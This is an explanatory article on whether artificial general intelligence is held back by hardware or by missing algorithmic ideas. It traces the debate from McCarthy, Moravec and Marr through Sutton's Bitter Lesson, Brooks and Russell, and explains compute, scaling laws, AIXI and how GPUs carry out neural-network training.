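# Is artificial general intelligence limited by hardware?

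## What would it mean for hardware to limit general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can do. Since the 1970s, researchers have disagreed about the main obstacle to building one. Some think computers have been too slow or too expensive. Others think computers were adequate long ago, or soon will be, and that people lack the right program to run on them. If hardware is the limit, AGI will arrive roughly when enough factories, electricity and money are available, and outsiders will be able to see it coming, whereas if ideas are the limit, one good idea could make AGI possible on existing machines.

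Part of the quarrel is over the word "limit", which people use for several different things. Pulling them apart takes a little vocabulary.

### What the computing is for

An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer can follow step by step. Programmers write most algorithms by hand, but since the early 2010s AI developers have mostly trained neural networks instead. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. During training, a program gives the network an example, such as a sentence with its last word missing, and the network outputs a guess. The program measures the error, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce it, and adjusts every weight slightly. It repeats this process over trillions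 of words. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a network for images, the first layers come to pick out edges and the deeper ones faces or objects, though no programmer wrote any rules about edges or faces.

In this debate, "algorithm" means more than hand-written code. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) includes the layout of the network, the schedule for adjusting its weights, and how developers divide a computing budget between a bigger network and more data.

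Nearly all of this work is arithmetic. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of real numbers, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, an accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning), performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and cost about $30,000, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from the research institute Epoch AI. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 at full speed would take more than 3,000 years to do that many, so developers run tens of thousands of chips at once for weeks or months.

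They spend on this scale because the return is fairly predictable. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. A stripped-down version, with compute alone, looks like this:

L = E + K/Cᵃ

Here L is the error, C is the training compute, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and K and a are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. If a is 0.1, for example, ten times the compute cuts the error above E by about a fifth, and the next tenfold increase cuts about a fifth of what remains. The law predicts error at a task such as guessing the next word, which is not the same as predicting intelligence. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can reliably forecast when a particular ability will appear.

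Training compute, the operations used to build a model, is needed only once, because anyone who holds the finished weights can copy them. Inference compute, the operations used to run the model, is needed again for every question a user asks. Experiment compute is used to try out research ideas. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the training runs that produced released models accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending, because they keep chips less busy than final runs do. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts OpenAI's inference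 spending in 2024 at $1.8 billion.

Inference compute can partly substitute for training compute, because a model that runs for longer can try several answers and keep the best. *GATE* treats a model trained with C operations and run with r times the usual inference compute as if it had been trained with C × r^(1/m) operations, with m between 1 and 2. At m = 2, a hundredfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. This stops working after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten, and running the model for even longer doesn't help if it is still too weak for the task.

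### Three claims under one name

The claim that hardware limits AGI can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The impossibility claim is that no program could produce general intelligence on today's machines. This covers every possible program, including those nobody has written, so a supporter has to identify a minimum amount of computation that all such programs would need. One working example would refute the claim. The claim's terms also need to be defined before anyone can test it. "Today's machines" might mean a laptop, a data centre or all the chips on Earth. "Could" has to mean "could in useful time", since a general-purpose computer with enough memory can run any program if given long enough.

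The discovery claim is that a suitable program for today's machines exists, but people cannot find it without more computing. Training is one such search, since a set of weights that runs on one computer may have taken a data centre to find. Research into new methods is another. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, warns that people may recognise a new approach as better only at sufficient scale, and that getting it to that scale takes a lot of work and money. That is a reason to take the discovery claim seriously. However, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a study of which algorithmic advances depend on large computers, notes that even an innovation that helps only on a large machine may first have turned up in a small experiment.

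The pace claim, that progress speeds up and slows down with the supply of computing, is the most modest of the three. It can be true even if the other two are false. The right program might fit on existing machines, and a clever enough person might be able to find it with very little computing, while today's laboratories still get ahead by adding chips each year. Evidence that they do so shows how the field works at present, but very little about what is possible on a given machine.

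In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, an analysis of old and new chess programs, the modern program Stockfish plays at champion level on a 100 MHz personal-computer processor from 1994. So the impossibility claim, applied to champion-level chess on a home computer, was already false in 1994, though someone who had watched chess programs improve with each faster machine could easily have believed it. The comparison doesn't settle the discovery claim, because programmers might have been able to write Stockfish in 1994 or might have needed the faster computers of later years to test their ideas. Chess is also a favorable case for old hardware. The same analysis found that chess programs built on neural networks, which AI developers are now building, carry over to slow hardware much less well.

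The home computer of 1994 is an example of hardware overhang, in which existing machines could run a capability that nobody yet knows how to program. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the forecasting research group AI Impacts, explains why this matters to forecasters. If the program for a powerful AI system arrives when suitable hardware is already plentiful, many such systems will probably exist soon after the first. If it arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first systems will be expensive and stay rare. People use the term in incompatible ways. *Taboo "compute overhang"* describes asking friends what it meant and getting different answers, and ends up favoring yet another meaning: the extent to which developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. That kind of overhang can exist even when developers already know how to write the program.

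### A test for a binding constraint

An input is a binding constraint if more of it, with everything else held fixed, would raise the output. In a workshop with ten bicycle frames and forty wheels, frames are the binding constraint, because the workshop could build another bicycle if it had another frame, but not if it had more wheels. For AI, the test is whether capability rises when hardware is added and the algorithms stay the same, and then whether it rises when the algorithms improve and the hardware stays the same.

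AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* leaves open how an AGI's performance would change if the same algorithms ran on more hardware, which the group had not investigated. The page does point out that the size of the gain depends on how it is measured. If each doubling of hardware added only twenty IQ points, the gain would look small on the IQ scale. But if twenty points above the cleverest human were enough to solve problems that have defeated thousands of scientists, the gain in discoveries would be enormous.

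Whether hardware is the limit also depends on which capability is meant. A chess program from the 1990s would play better on a modern data centre, but it still could not write a letter. More hardware improves the ability an algorithm already has, which may or may not bring it closer to general intelligence.

History doesn't provide a clean test either, because the inputs have grown together. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar, spending on hardware and algorithmic efficiency have all risen exponentially over the past decade. Testing the discovery claim also requires measuring a different output, the number of better algorithms that a fixed number of researchers find when given more compute for experiments.

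Hardware and algorithms may multiply each other's effects, unlike the frames and wheels in the workshop. The workshop needs frames and wheels in fixed proportions, so at most times only one of them limits output. If hardware and algorithms multiply, more of either always helps, and it makes little sense to ask which is *the* limit, though one can still ask which costs less to increase.

### Effective compute

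Much recent research assumes that algorithmic efficiency (S) and physical compute (C) multiply, so that effective compute is S × C. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) was an early paper to use this idea, combining trends in hardware and algorithms on one graph. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) defines one algorithm as twice as efficient as another if it reaches the same benchmark score with half the compute.

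Suppose a laboratory has a machine that delivers 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, and its trained model scores 60 on an exam. The laboratory can buy nine more identical machines, or its researchers can find a method that reaches any given score with a tenth of the operations.

| | Efficiency (S) | Physical compute (C) | Effective compute (S × C) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ | 60 |
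| Ten machines | 1 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ | 70 |
| New method | 10 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ | 70 |

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. If S × C replaces C in the scaling law, the predicted error is the same whichever factor grew. Nobody could tell from the two scores of 70 which laboratory bought chips and which had the idea.

The compute that a new algorithm saves can depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines an algorithm's compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), where the new algorithm with C/f(C) operations matches the old one with C. The table assumes that f is 10 for any given score. But f might be 10 for an old run of 10²⁵ FLOP and only 2 for one of 10²² FLOP, in which case a laboratory with a small machine would see a modest improvement and may not bother with it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* calls such advances compute-dependent,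 and some of them do harm at small scale. Those algorithms can't substitute for a bigger machine, because they are only better when run on one. Multiplying S by C hides this dependence and so understates hardware's contribution. Measurements disagree about how fast efficiency has improved.

The equivalence also fails when some steps of a computation must happen one after another, because nine extra machines don't speed up those steps, while an algorithm that needs fewer of them does save time. It can also fail when the laboratory has run out of good text, since ten machines may then have little new to train on. *GATE* omits both complications to keep its model simple, but it does include a difference in timing. A better algorithm gets more out of every chip the laboratory already owns, whereas a better chip design improves only the chips it buys from then on.

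The failure that matters most for AGI occurs when the old algorithm could not have reached the same result with any amount of compute, which leaves the compute-equivalent gain undefined. People who think AGI awaits a missing idea are, in effect, saying that general intelligence is such a case, while people who expect to reach it by scaling up present methods disagree.

### Which general intelligence?

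The answer also depends on what counts as AGI. Bengio and colleagues define it as a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, which they distinguish from physical ones. Genewein and colleagues require only that it match the median human on most cognitive tasks. A system with no body could qualify under either definition. A broader definition requires AGI to be able to do any job a person can do, including plumbing and nursing.

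The *International AI Safety Report* includes a scenario for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In it, AI systems match or surpass humans at cognitive work but still largely lag behind in most physical tasks. These systems would count as AGI under the cognitive definition but not under the broader one.

What counts as hardware depends on the definition of general intelligence. For desk work, it means chips, memory and the cables between them, and an answer that takes an hour may still be good. For physical work, it also includes motors, hands, sensors and batteries. To catch a falling cup, a robot has to finish its computing in a fraction of a second, on a chip it carries or over a very fast link. Doubling the world's data centres might greatly improve a system that drafts contracts but would barely help a robot if its main limitation were clumsy fingers.

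The answer can also depend on cost. A definition that sets no limit on cost would include a machine that fills a data centre and does the work of one clerk. That machine would refute the impossibility claim, but it would not replace many clerks until computing became far cheaper or someone found a more efficient algorithm.

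## Why have many researchers held that the missing part is knowing what to compute?

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, thought in 1976 that the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. He still held this view after three decades of faster computers, writing in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, an introduction for lay readers, that the earlier machines had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them" (McCarthy, 2007).

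He offered this as his own opinion and gave no calculation for it. He based it on his view that programs had plenty of speed and memory but were limited by which mechanisms of thought their designers understood well enough to write down. He thought this explained why a program could do things that children learn only as teenagers and still fail at things a two-year-old can do.

### A medical program without common sense

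Mycin, a program from the 1970s, advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. McCarthy (1983) reported in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. But if a user told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, Mycin prescribed two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then. Even a computer a million times faster would have given the same prescription, because Mycin's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs but contained nothing about death or about two processes going on at once, such as a drug killing bacteria while the patient loses fluid.

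McCarthy listed other things people know that programs of the time handled badly or not at all: how actions change a situation, what the hidden side of an object probably looks like, who is likely to know what, and what other people want. He also had a reason to think that this knowledge doesn't need much arithmetic. If he spilled the glass of water on his podium, everyone in the room would know that the water wouldn't splash ten feet. Most people have never learned the equations of fluid flow, and nobody could solve them in time to jump out of the way, so people must have some method that takes less computation. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that the method would take little enough computation for a computer from the 1970s.

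Programs had been learning since the 1950s, but McCarthy argued that they couldn't learn all this from twenty years of experience, as a person does, because they learned only by tuning numbers. Arthur Samuel's checkers program found the best values for its parameters, but some of the behaviour Samuel wanted was impossible under any setting, so more practice could not have helped. McCarthy said a learning program needs to represent behaviour so that a small change in behaviour is a small change in the representation. Neural networks arguably have this property, since training works by nudging each weight slightly. If so, an idea answered his objection, but it turned out to need a great deal of computing.

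John McCarthy would not predict when the missing ideas would arrive, except to say that human-level AI would take between 5 and 500 years. Some very simple ideas have taken a long time. In a recorded talk, *John McCarthy*, he pointed out that Leibniz invented binary numbers but not the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not", which George Boole invented 150 years later.

### Marr's three levels

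David Marr, a neuroscientist at MIT, gave researchers a more systematic way to say that something other than speed was missing. In *Vision*, which appeared in 1982 after his death, he argued that a full explanation of any information-processing system needs three levels:

- The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute.
- The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other.
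- The implementation level covers the physical machinery that carries out the steps.

Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level it does addition, and addition is right because shoppers expect that the order of the items won't affect the bill and that buying something and returning it will cost nothing. At the algorithmic level, the register might use decimal digits and carry the one, or it might use binary. The implementation could be cogs or transistors.

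A faster chip changes the implementation, which doesn't help an engineer who can't say what the machine should compute. Marr thought the study of vision was largely in that position. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, because feathers make sense only to someone who understands aerodynamics.

In practice, the levels are less separate. An engineer with a slow machine may have to compute something easier, so hardware also affects the choice of what to compute, Marr's top level. Researchers can use Marr's scheme to identify the kinds of knowledge they need, but not to determine which kind is scarce.

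### The argument, premise by premise

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a faster computer running the wrong algorithm just gets to the wrong answer sooner. He added that people would not know how to make a machine intelligent even if it were the size of the universe.

Put together, the case goes roughly like this:

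1. Running a program faster brings its answer sooner but doesn't improve the answer.
2. No program that people know how to write would be generally intelligent, however fast it ran.
3. Some program that would be generally intelligent could run on existing machines.
4. People could find that program without much faster machines.

So people haven't built AGI because they don't know what program to run. None of these writers states the full argument, and its supporters tend to leave out the last premise, although the conclusion depends on it.

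The claim about speed holds for Mycin but not for programs that keep improving their answer for as long as they run. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Stuart Russell*, Russell described the chess program he wrote as a schoolboy in the 1970s. He had eight seconds of computer time per run. Reading his punched cards and compiling the code took five seconds, which left enough time for one move. A faster machine would have let the program look further ahead and probably play better. Neural networks also improve with more training compute, as the scaling laws describe.

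Faster hardware still won't let a program solve kinds of problems its design doesn't cover. In the interview *Stuart J. Russell*, Russell told the writer Martin Ford that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi, could not play poker or drive a car. It was designed for games in which the whole board is visible and the rules are known, but a card player or a driver has to estimate what they can't see. This weaker form of the premise holds, but it doesn't settle how wide a range of problems a given design covers, which is most of what people disagree about in the case of large neural networks.

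The claim that a suitable program would fit on existing machines is true for chess, since a home computer from 1994 can run a champion-level program. For general intelligence, the claim rests on a comparison with people. McCarthy held that if a computer needs a lot of computation to match a person, its designers must have failed to understand some efficient mechanism for doing the job. He said Deep Blue made up for what it lacked by doing many millions of times as much computation as a human player. But nobody can see how much computation a grandmaster's brain does. A grandmaster may consciously follow a few dozen lines of play while his brain does an enormous amount of pattern recognition that he never notices, in which case the efficient mechanism may not exist.

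### What unlimited computing would buy

Taken literally, the premise that no known program would be generally intelligent at any speed is false, or nearly so. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to collect reward in any environment a computer could simulate. It treats the world as an unknown program q that takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations and rewards. At every decision, the agent considers every program that would have produced everything it has observed so far. Each gets a weight of 2^(−length of q), which halves with every extra bit, so simple explanations count for more. The agent then scores every possible plan, including plans that depend on what it sees later:

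value of plan = Σ 2^(−length of q) × total reward from following the plan in world q

It takes the first action of the highest-value plan, observes what happens, and starts again. It needs no prior information about chess, cholera or water.

No real computer can run AIXI, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce an output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this. Hutter therefore also defined a version that considers only decision-making programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. It follows the program with the highest proven self-rating. Each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, because there are about 2^l programs to try.

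The amount of computation this takes depends almost entirely on l. The figures in the table are for programs that each finish in one step (t = 1), an unrealistically generous assumption, and a machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps per second, about the speed of one H100.

| Longest program (l) | The same length in text | Steps per decision | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 6 characters | 10¹⁵ | 1 second |
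| 100 bits | 12 characters | 10³⁰ | 40 million years |
| 1,000 bits | 125 characters | 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁷⁸ years |

The last row follows from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1000 × 0.30103) ≈ 10³⁰¹. A program of 1,000 bits is about as long as a short sentence. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, enough for a single decision with l just under 400. Russell's remark about a machine the size of the universe is therefore compatible with AIXI, because even that machine would be much too small.

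Faster hardware hardly helps a search like this. In the same time, a machine ten times as fast can handle programs 3.3 bits longer, and a machine a million times as fast gains only 20 bits, less than three characters of text. Any practical route to intelligence has to avoid trying every program, and that takes knowledge of algorithms.

AIXI doesn't completely settle what to compute, even with unlimited computing power. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the agent's behaviour depends on which programming language it uses to measure program length, and that with a badly chosen language it can behave very stupidly. But AIXI does change the question to how to write a generally intelligent program for a machine that somebody could build. Hardware is again part of that question, because the machines people can build keep getting faster.

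Russell built this dependence on the machine into his definition of intelligence. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, starts from the fact that any real machine has finite speed and memory, so only finitely many programs can run on it. Some program among them does better than the rest in the environments it will face. Russell calls it the bounded optimal program, and says that this is what AI researchers should aim for. If V(p, M) is how well program p does on machine M, the target is

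p* = the program p that fits on M and has the highest V(p, M)

V(p*, M) is the most that anyone could get out of the machine, and better hardware raises it. The difference between V(p*, M) and V(p, M), where p is the program people actually have, is the performance they lose by not knowing the best program. McCarthy thought that V(p*, M) had already reached human level for the computers of the 1970s. Nobody can check this, because nobody knows how to calculate p* except for very simple machines and environments.

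A good program has to decide what to think about. Suppose a player has one move that guarantees a draw and another that looks slightly worse but might win. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Russell explained that the uncertain move deserves more thought because it could change the player's decision, while thinking more about an obvious blunder would be a waste. He and his colleagues used this principle to build Othello and backgammon programs that he says were much more efficient than the standard search method of the time.

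### Moravec's case for raw power

Moravec (1976), then a doctoral student in McCarthy's laboratory, argued against McCarthy's view in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*. He estimated that the computers of the day were about a million times weaker than a human nervous system, and he blamed this gap for the field's disappointing progress.

Moravec began with the evolution of intelligence in animals. Octopuses, crows and mammals became clever independently, long after their lineages separated. In a film he describes, an octopus faced with a lobster in a corked fishbowl goes back and forth to its lair in frustration, then wraps its arms around the bowl and pulls out the cork. Moravec reasoned that if evolution produced intelligence several times, it can't depend on some rare trick. The animals closest to humans in intelligence do all have very large nervous systems.

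Like Marr, he drew a lesson from flight, but a different one. He argued that flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough power for the weight, but that with enough power even a shingle will fly. Engineers refined their aerodynamics after they had some bad aeroplanes to experiment with. In his view, AI researchers were instead trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles. They spent their time looking for methods that needed little enough computation to run on their computers, with no evidence that such methods existed. Faster machines would have let them try methods that needed more computation and learn from the results.

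Moravec also gave a more abstract argument, which is probably his best. The search for the most efficient arrangement of parts grows exponentially with the number of parts. With 20 yes-or-no choices, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, designs to compare. A designer who splits the choices into four groups of five and settles each group separately has only 4 × 2⁵ = 128 partial designs to compare, plus some work to fit the groups together. That is far quicker, but the result will usually be bigger and slower than the best design. Programmers make the same trade-off when they write in a convenient language that runs slowly. So the first intelligent program anyone finds will probably need a much more powerful machine than the best program would.

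This is an objection to the premise that people could find the program without faster machines, not to the premise that some program would fit on the machines they had.

Moravec expected that a million dollars would buy human-equivalent computing within ten years. Computers in 1986 were far less powerful than that, so the absence of AGI in the 1980s is little evidence for or against his view of the value of raw power.

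McCarthy replied seventeen days later, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful, which was a thousand times the power Moravec had asked for. He also called it "simply false" that people knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems.

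He proposed a test of this. By Moravec's own estimates, a PDP-10, the laboratory's computer, would need about 160,000 seconds to process one large image as fully as a person does. A newer model would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. If slowness were the only obstacle, researchers could run the newer machine overnight and have human-level vision of one picture by morning, but they had no program that could do this.

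The test works against anyone who claims to have the right program already. It works less well if the program has to be learned, as it eventually was in computer vision. At nine hours an image, one pass through a million training pictures would have taken about a thousand years. McCarthy was right that nobody had the program, but those machines were also too slow to train one.

Moravec later narrowed his claim. In *Ripples and Puddles* he wrote that the idea that hardware is sufficient can seem plausible for reasoning but is "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. This gives another explanation for McCarthy's observation about two-year-olds. Seeing and grasping may take far more arithmetic than the algebra a teenager struggles with, even though they feel easy.

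### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton made the best-known modern case for computation. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computing have eventually beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem by a large margin.

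The reason he gives is the falling price of computing. Most researchers work as if the computer they have is the one they will always have, and on a fixed computer the obvious way to improve a program is to build in more human knowledge. This nearly always helps at first. But a little later than the end of a typical research project, much more computing is available, and programs full of hand-made knowledge are badly placed to use it. His examples are these:

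- In chess, most researchers were trying to capture how people understand the game. Deep Blue won with massive, deep search.
- In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge. Success came twenty years after chess, from search combined with learning through self-play.
- In speech recognition, a competition in the 1970s set programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract against statistical models that did much more computation. The statistical models won, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
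- In vision, researchers built programs around edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features. Neural networks with much less built in replaced them.

The vision example counts against using Marr as a guide to building machines. His own theory of how people see relied mainly on edges and simple solid shapes, and engineers got better results after they dropped it. But trained networks do learn to detect edges, so Marr may have been right about part of what vision computes and wrong to think that people had to work it out before they could build machines that see.

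McCarthy's side also made a bad prediction about Go. In 2007, McCarthy called the weakness of Go programs scandalous and thought they lacked a method people use, which is to divide a position into smaller ones, analyse each, and then work out how they interact. Russell said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and others had also expected Go to require this, and had hoped it would teach them something useful for the real world. But nobody programmed the method into AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that later beat the best human players. Russell found this slightly disappointing, because AlphaGo's design isn't very different from that of Deep Blue, or even of Samuel's checkers program.

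AlphaGo didn't win at Go through raw computing power alone. It looks 40 to 60 moves ahead, and Russell estimates that there are around 10²⁰⁰ possible continuations at that depth. AlphaGo can examine only a minute fraction of them, so its play depends heavily on which ones it picks. Russell says that even with the search switched off, it still plays at a professional level by using what it has learned about positions.

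Sutton's examples also come from tasks where success is easy to measure, which may not be true of general intelligence. A game has a winner, and a recording or a photograph can come with the right answer attached, so a program can measure its own success millions of times. It is harder to define a score for running a hospital well. And Sutton listed only cases in which computation won, so we can't use them to judge how often knowledge won.

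McCarthy and Sutton disagree most deeply about how compact the missing knowledge is. McCarthy thought common sense was hard to formalise but that people could eventually write down its principles. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only the methods a machine needs to discover those contents for itself. His view also requires people to know what to compute, because they still have to invent those methods of learning.

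### The replies

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had spent much of his career at MIT, replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that Sutton had counted only one kind of human effort. The networks that learned to label photographs had a front end that people designed to recognise an object wherever it appears in the frame. Making the network learn this as well would, he wrote, increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the network's layout, design the training and label the pictures, so their ingenuity has moved from the program to the work around it.

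Brooks gives the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had no such rule, and working out an object's true colour from camera pixels is difficult. Brooks says that collecting enough labelled pictures to teach the network is just another way for people to build the knowledge in. He also objects that training on this scale costs more than a university department can afford, and that self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computing, while a brain uses 20.

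Later research has weakened his point about the front end. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a network with much less built-in knowledge of images. When they trained it on about a million pictures, it did somewhat worse than networks of the kind Brooks described. When they trained it on 300 million, it matched or beat them. The built-in knowledge therefore reduced the data and computing needed, but a laboratory with enough of both could do without it, much as Sutton would predict. But people also had to invent the new network, so Brooks's broader complaint about the accounting stands.

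Sutton doubts that language models are the next example of his lesson, although many people who build them quote it. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models use massive computation but also rely on a lot of human knowledge, since they learn to imitate what people have written. He argued that they don't learn from the consequences of their own actions and that the supply of text will run out. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as happened to earlier methods built on human knowledge. Developers now train language models partly by trial and error, on problems whose answers a program can check. This partly addresses his objection, though the models still start from human text.

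Stuart Russell calls the present approach "fundamentally impoverished" and says developers have hidden its limits by scaling up, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview from February. He says that since 2012 the field has concentrated almost entirely on training circuits, which are far less expressive than programs. A circuit passes its input through a fixed number of layers and stops, while a program can repeat a step as often as the problem requires. A few lines of code can therefore multiply numbers of any length, but a fixed circuit can handle them only up to some maximum size. Russell sees the amount of data that networks need as a symptom of this limitation, since a person may learn from four or five examples what a current system learns from four or five billion. He compares the industry to people who see a steam generator the size of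 a living room and decide to keep enlarging it until it is a power station.

The contrast between circuits and programs holds for a single pass through a network. It is weaker for a language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back in, because this gives the model a loop. According to Stellar Moments, Russell does not think scaling up such reasoning models will be enough either. Unlike McCarthy's opinion about the computers of the 1970s, this prediction can be refuted, and will be if developers reach AGI by enlarging networks of the present kind.

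### What each side grants

McCarthy conceded more to Moravec than people usually remember. He wrote in his *Comments* that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include the million-fold increase in processing ..." that Moravec wanted. He still thought that a good enough program would run on the machines of 1976, but he accepted that people might need much better machines to find it, which is close to the discovery claim.

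Moravec supposed that physics allows a vastly smaller and more efficient equivalent of a human being, and that evolution hadn't had the time or space to produce it. He expected progress to require occasional insights as well as faster machines. Sutton allows that human knowledge and computation needn't conflict, although researchers who spend time on one have less for the other. In speech recognition, he writes, computing power proved effective once it was plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use". Finding that means is most of what McCarthy was asking for. Brooks accepts that Sutton's examples are good but objects to the conclusion Sutton draws from them.

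In a 1977 essay, Marr had already allowed for cases that fit Sutton's view. He suggested that some problems have no tidy theory, because the simplest description of the solution is a large number of processes acting at once. His example was predicting how a protein folds. AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, has since solved much of that problem by learning from known structures. But in the interview that Stellar Moments summarises, Russell counts AlphaFold as a success for careful engineering built on domain knowledge, so both sides can cite it as evidence.

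Russell admitted to Ford that it had been something of a surprise to learn that researchers already had the tools for successful machine perception decades ago and weren't using them properly. The early deep networks dated from the late 1980s and early 1990s. For perception, at least, researchers had known roughly what to compute for about twenty years before they added large datasets, much bigger networks and the latest hardware.

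## What did graphics processors change for machine learning?

Manufacturers designed the graphics processing unit (GPU) to draw video games. Between 2004 and 2013, researchers worked out how to run and then train neural networks on it, which cut some training runs from weeks to days. Over the same years, neural networks went from a minority interest to the leading method in computer vision. This is some evidence that hardware had been holding the field back, but the case is less clear than people often suggest, partly because some of the reported speed-ups were inflated, and partly because better algorithms and much bigger datasets arrived at about the same time.

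### One instruction, many numbers

Engineers design an ordinary processor, or CPU, to finish a single task quickly. They spend much of the chip's area on caches, which keep recently used data close by, and on circuits that predict the next instruction so that work on it can start early. Drawing a game, by contrast, means running the same short calculation for each of a million or so pixels, and no pixel has to wait for another. A single pixel can take a while, as long as the whole frame is ready on time. So the designers of graphics processors, or GPUs, gave up speed on any single calculation and used the space for many more arithmetic units.

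Several of the early experiments used Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008 with 240 arithmetic units in 30 groups of eight. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, explain how each group works. The group fetches one instruction at a time, such as "multiply these two numbers", and its eight units carry it out on 32 different pairs of numbers over four clock cycles. If the 32 calculations have to wait for data from memory, the group switches to another set of 32 and comes back later. Each group can keep 32 sets in progress, so the card can have 30 × 32 × 32 = 30,720 calculations under way, usually all running the same program.

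The arrangement works badly when the calculations require different instructions. If half of a group of 32 requires one instruction and half requires another, the group has to run both in turn, with half its capacity idle each time. A conventional chess program gains little from a GPU because it constantly chooses what to do next based on what it has just found.

Lee and colleagues compared the GTX 280 with an Intel CPU, the Core i7-960, which had four cores that could each work on four numbers at once. The CPU's peak was 102 billion FLOP/s. The GTX 280's was 311 billion, or 933 billion for programs that could use all of the card's special instructions. The card also had more memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. It could move 141 billion bytes per second, against the CPU's 32 billion.

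### The arithmetic of one layer

Suppose a unit in a neural network has two inputs, 2 and 3, with weights of 0.5 and 0.1. In the forward pass, its output is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3. If the right answer is 1.0, the output is 0.3 too high.

In the backward pass, the program multiplies this error by each input, giving 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, to find out how much each weight matters. It then multiplies each result by a step size of 0.05 and subtracts it from the corresponding weight. The weights become 0.47 and 0.055, and the output falls to 1.105. The program also multiplies the error by each of the old weights, giving 0.15 and 0.03, and uses these numbers as the errors for the layer below. Repeating this from the last layer to the first is called backpropagation.

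A real layer has hundreds or thousands of units, and the program usually handles a batch of examples together. Let X be a matrix with one column of inputs per example, W a matrix with one row of weights per unit, and D a matrix of errors. The layer's work is then:

- Forward pass: Y = f(WX)
- Changes to the weights: G = DXᵀ
- Errors for the layer below: WᵀD
- Update: W becomes W − step size × G

f is the activation function, a simple curve that the network applies to each sum (the example with two inputs left it out). D already accounts for the slope of f, and ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. Almost all the arithmetic is in the three matrix products. With N inputs, M units and L examples, each product takes about 2 × M × N × L operations. Training a network on an example therefore takes about three times as many operations as running it, or six per weight in a layer like this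 one.

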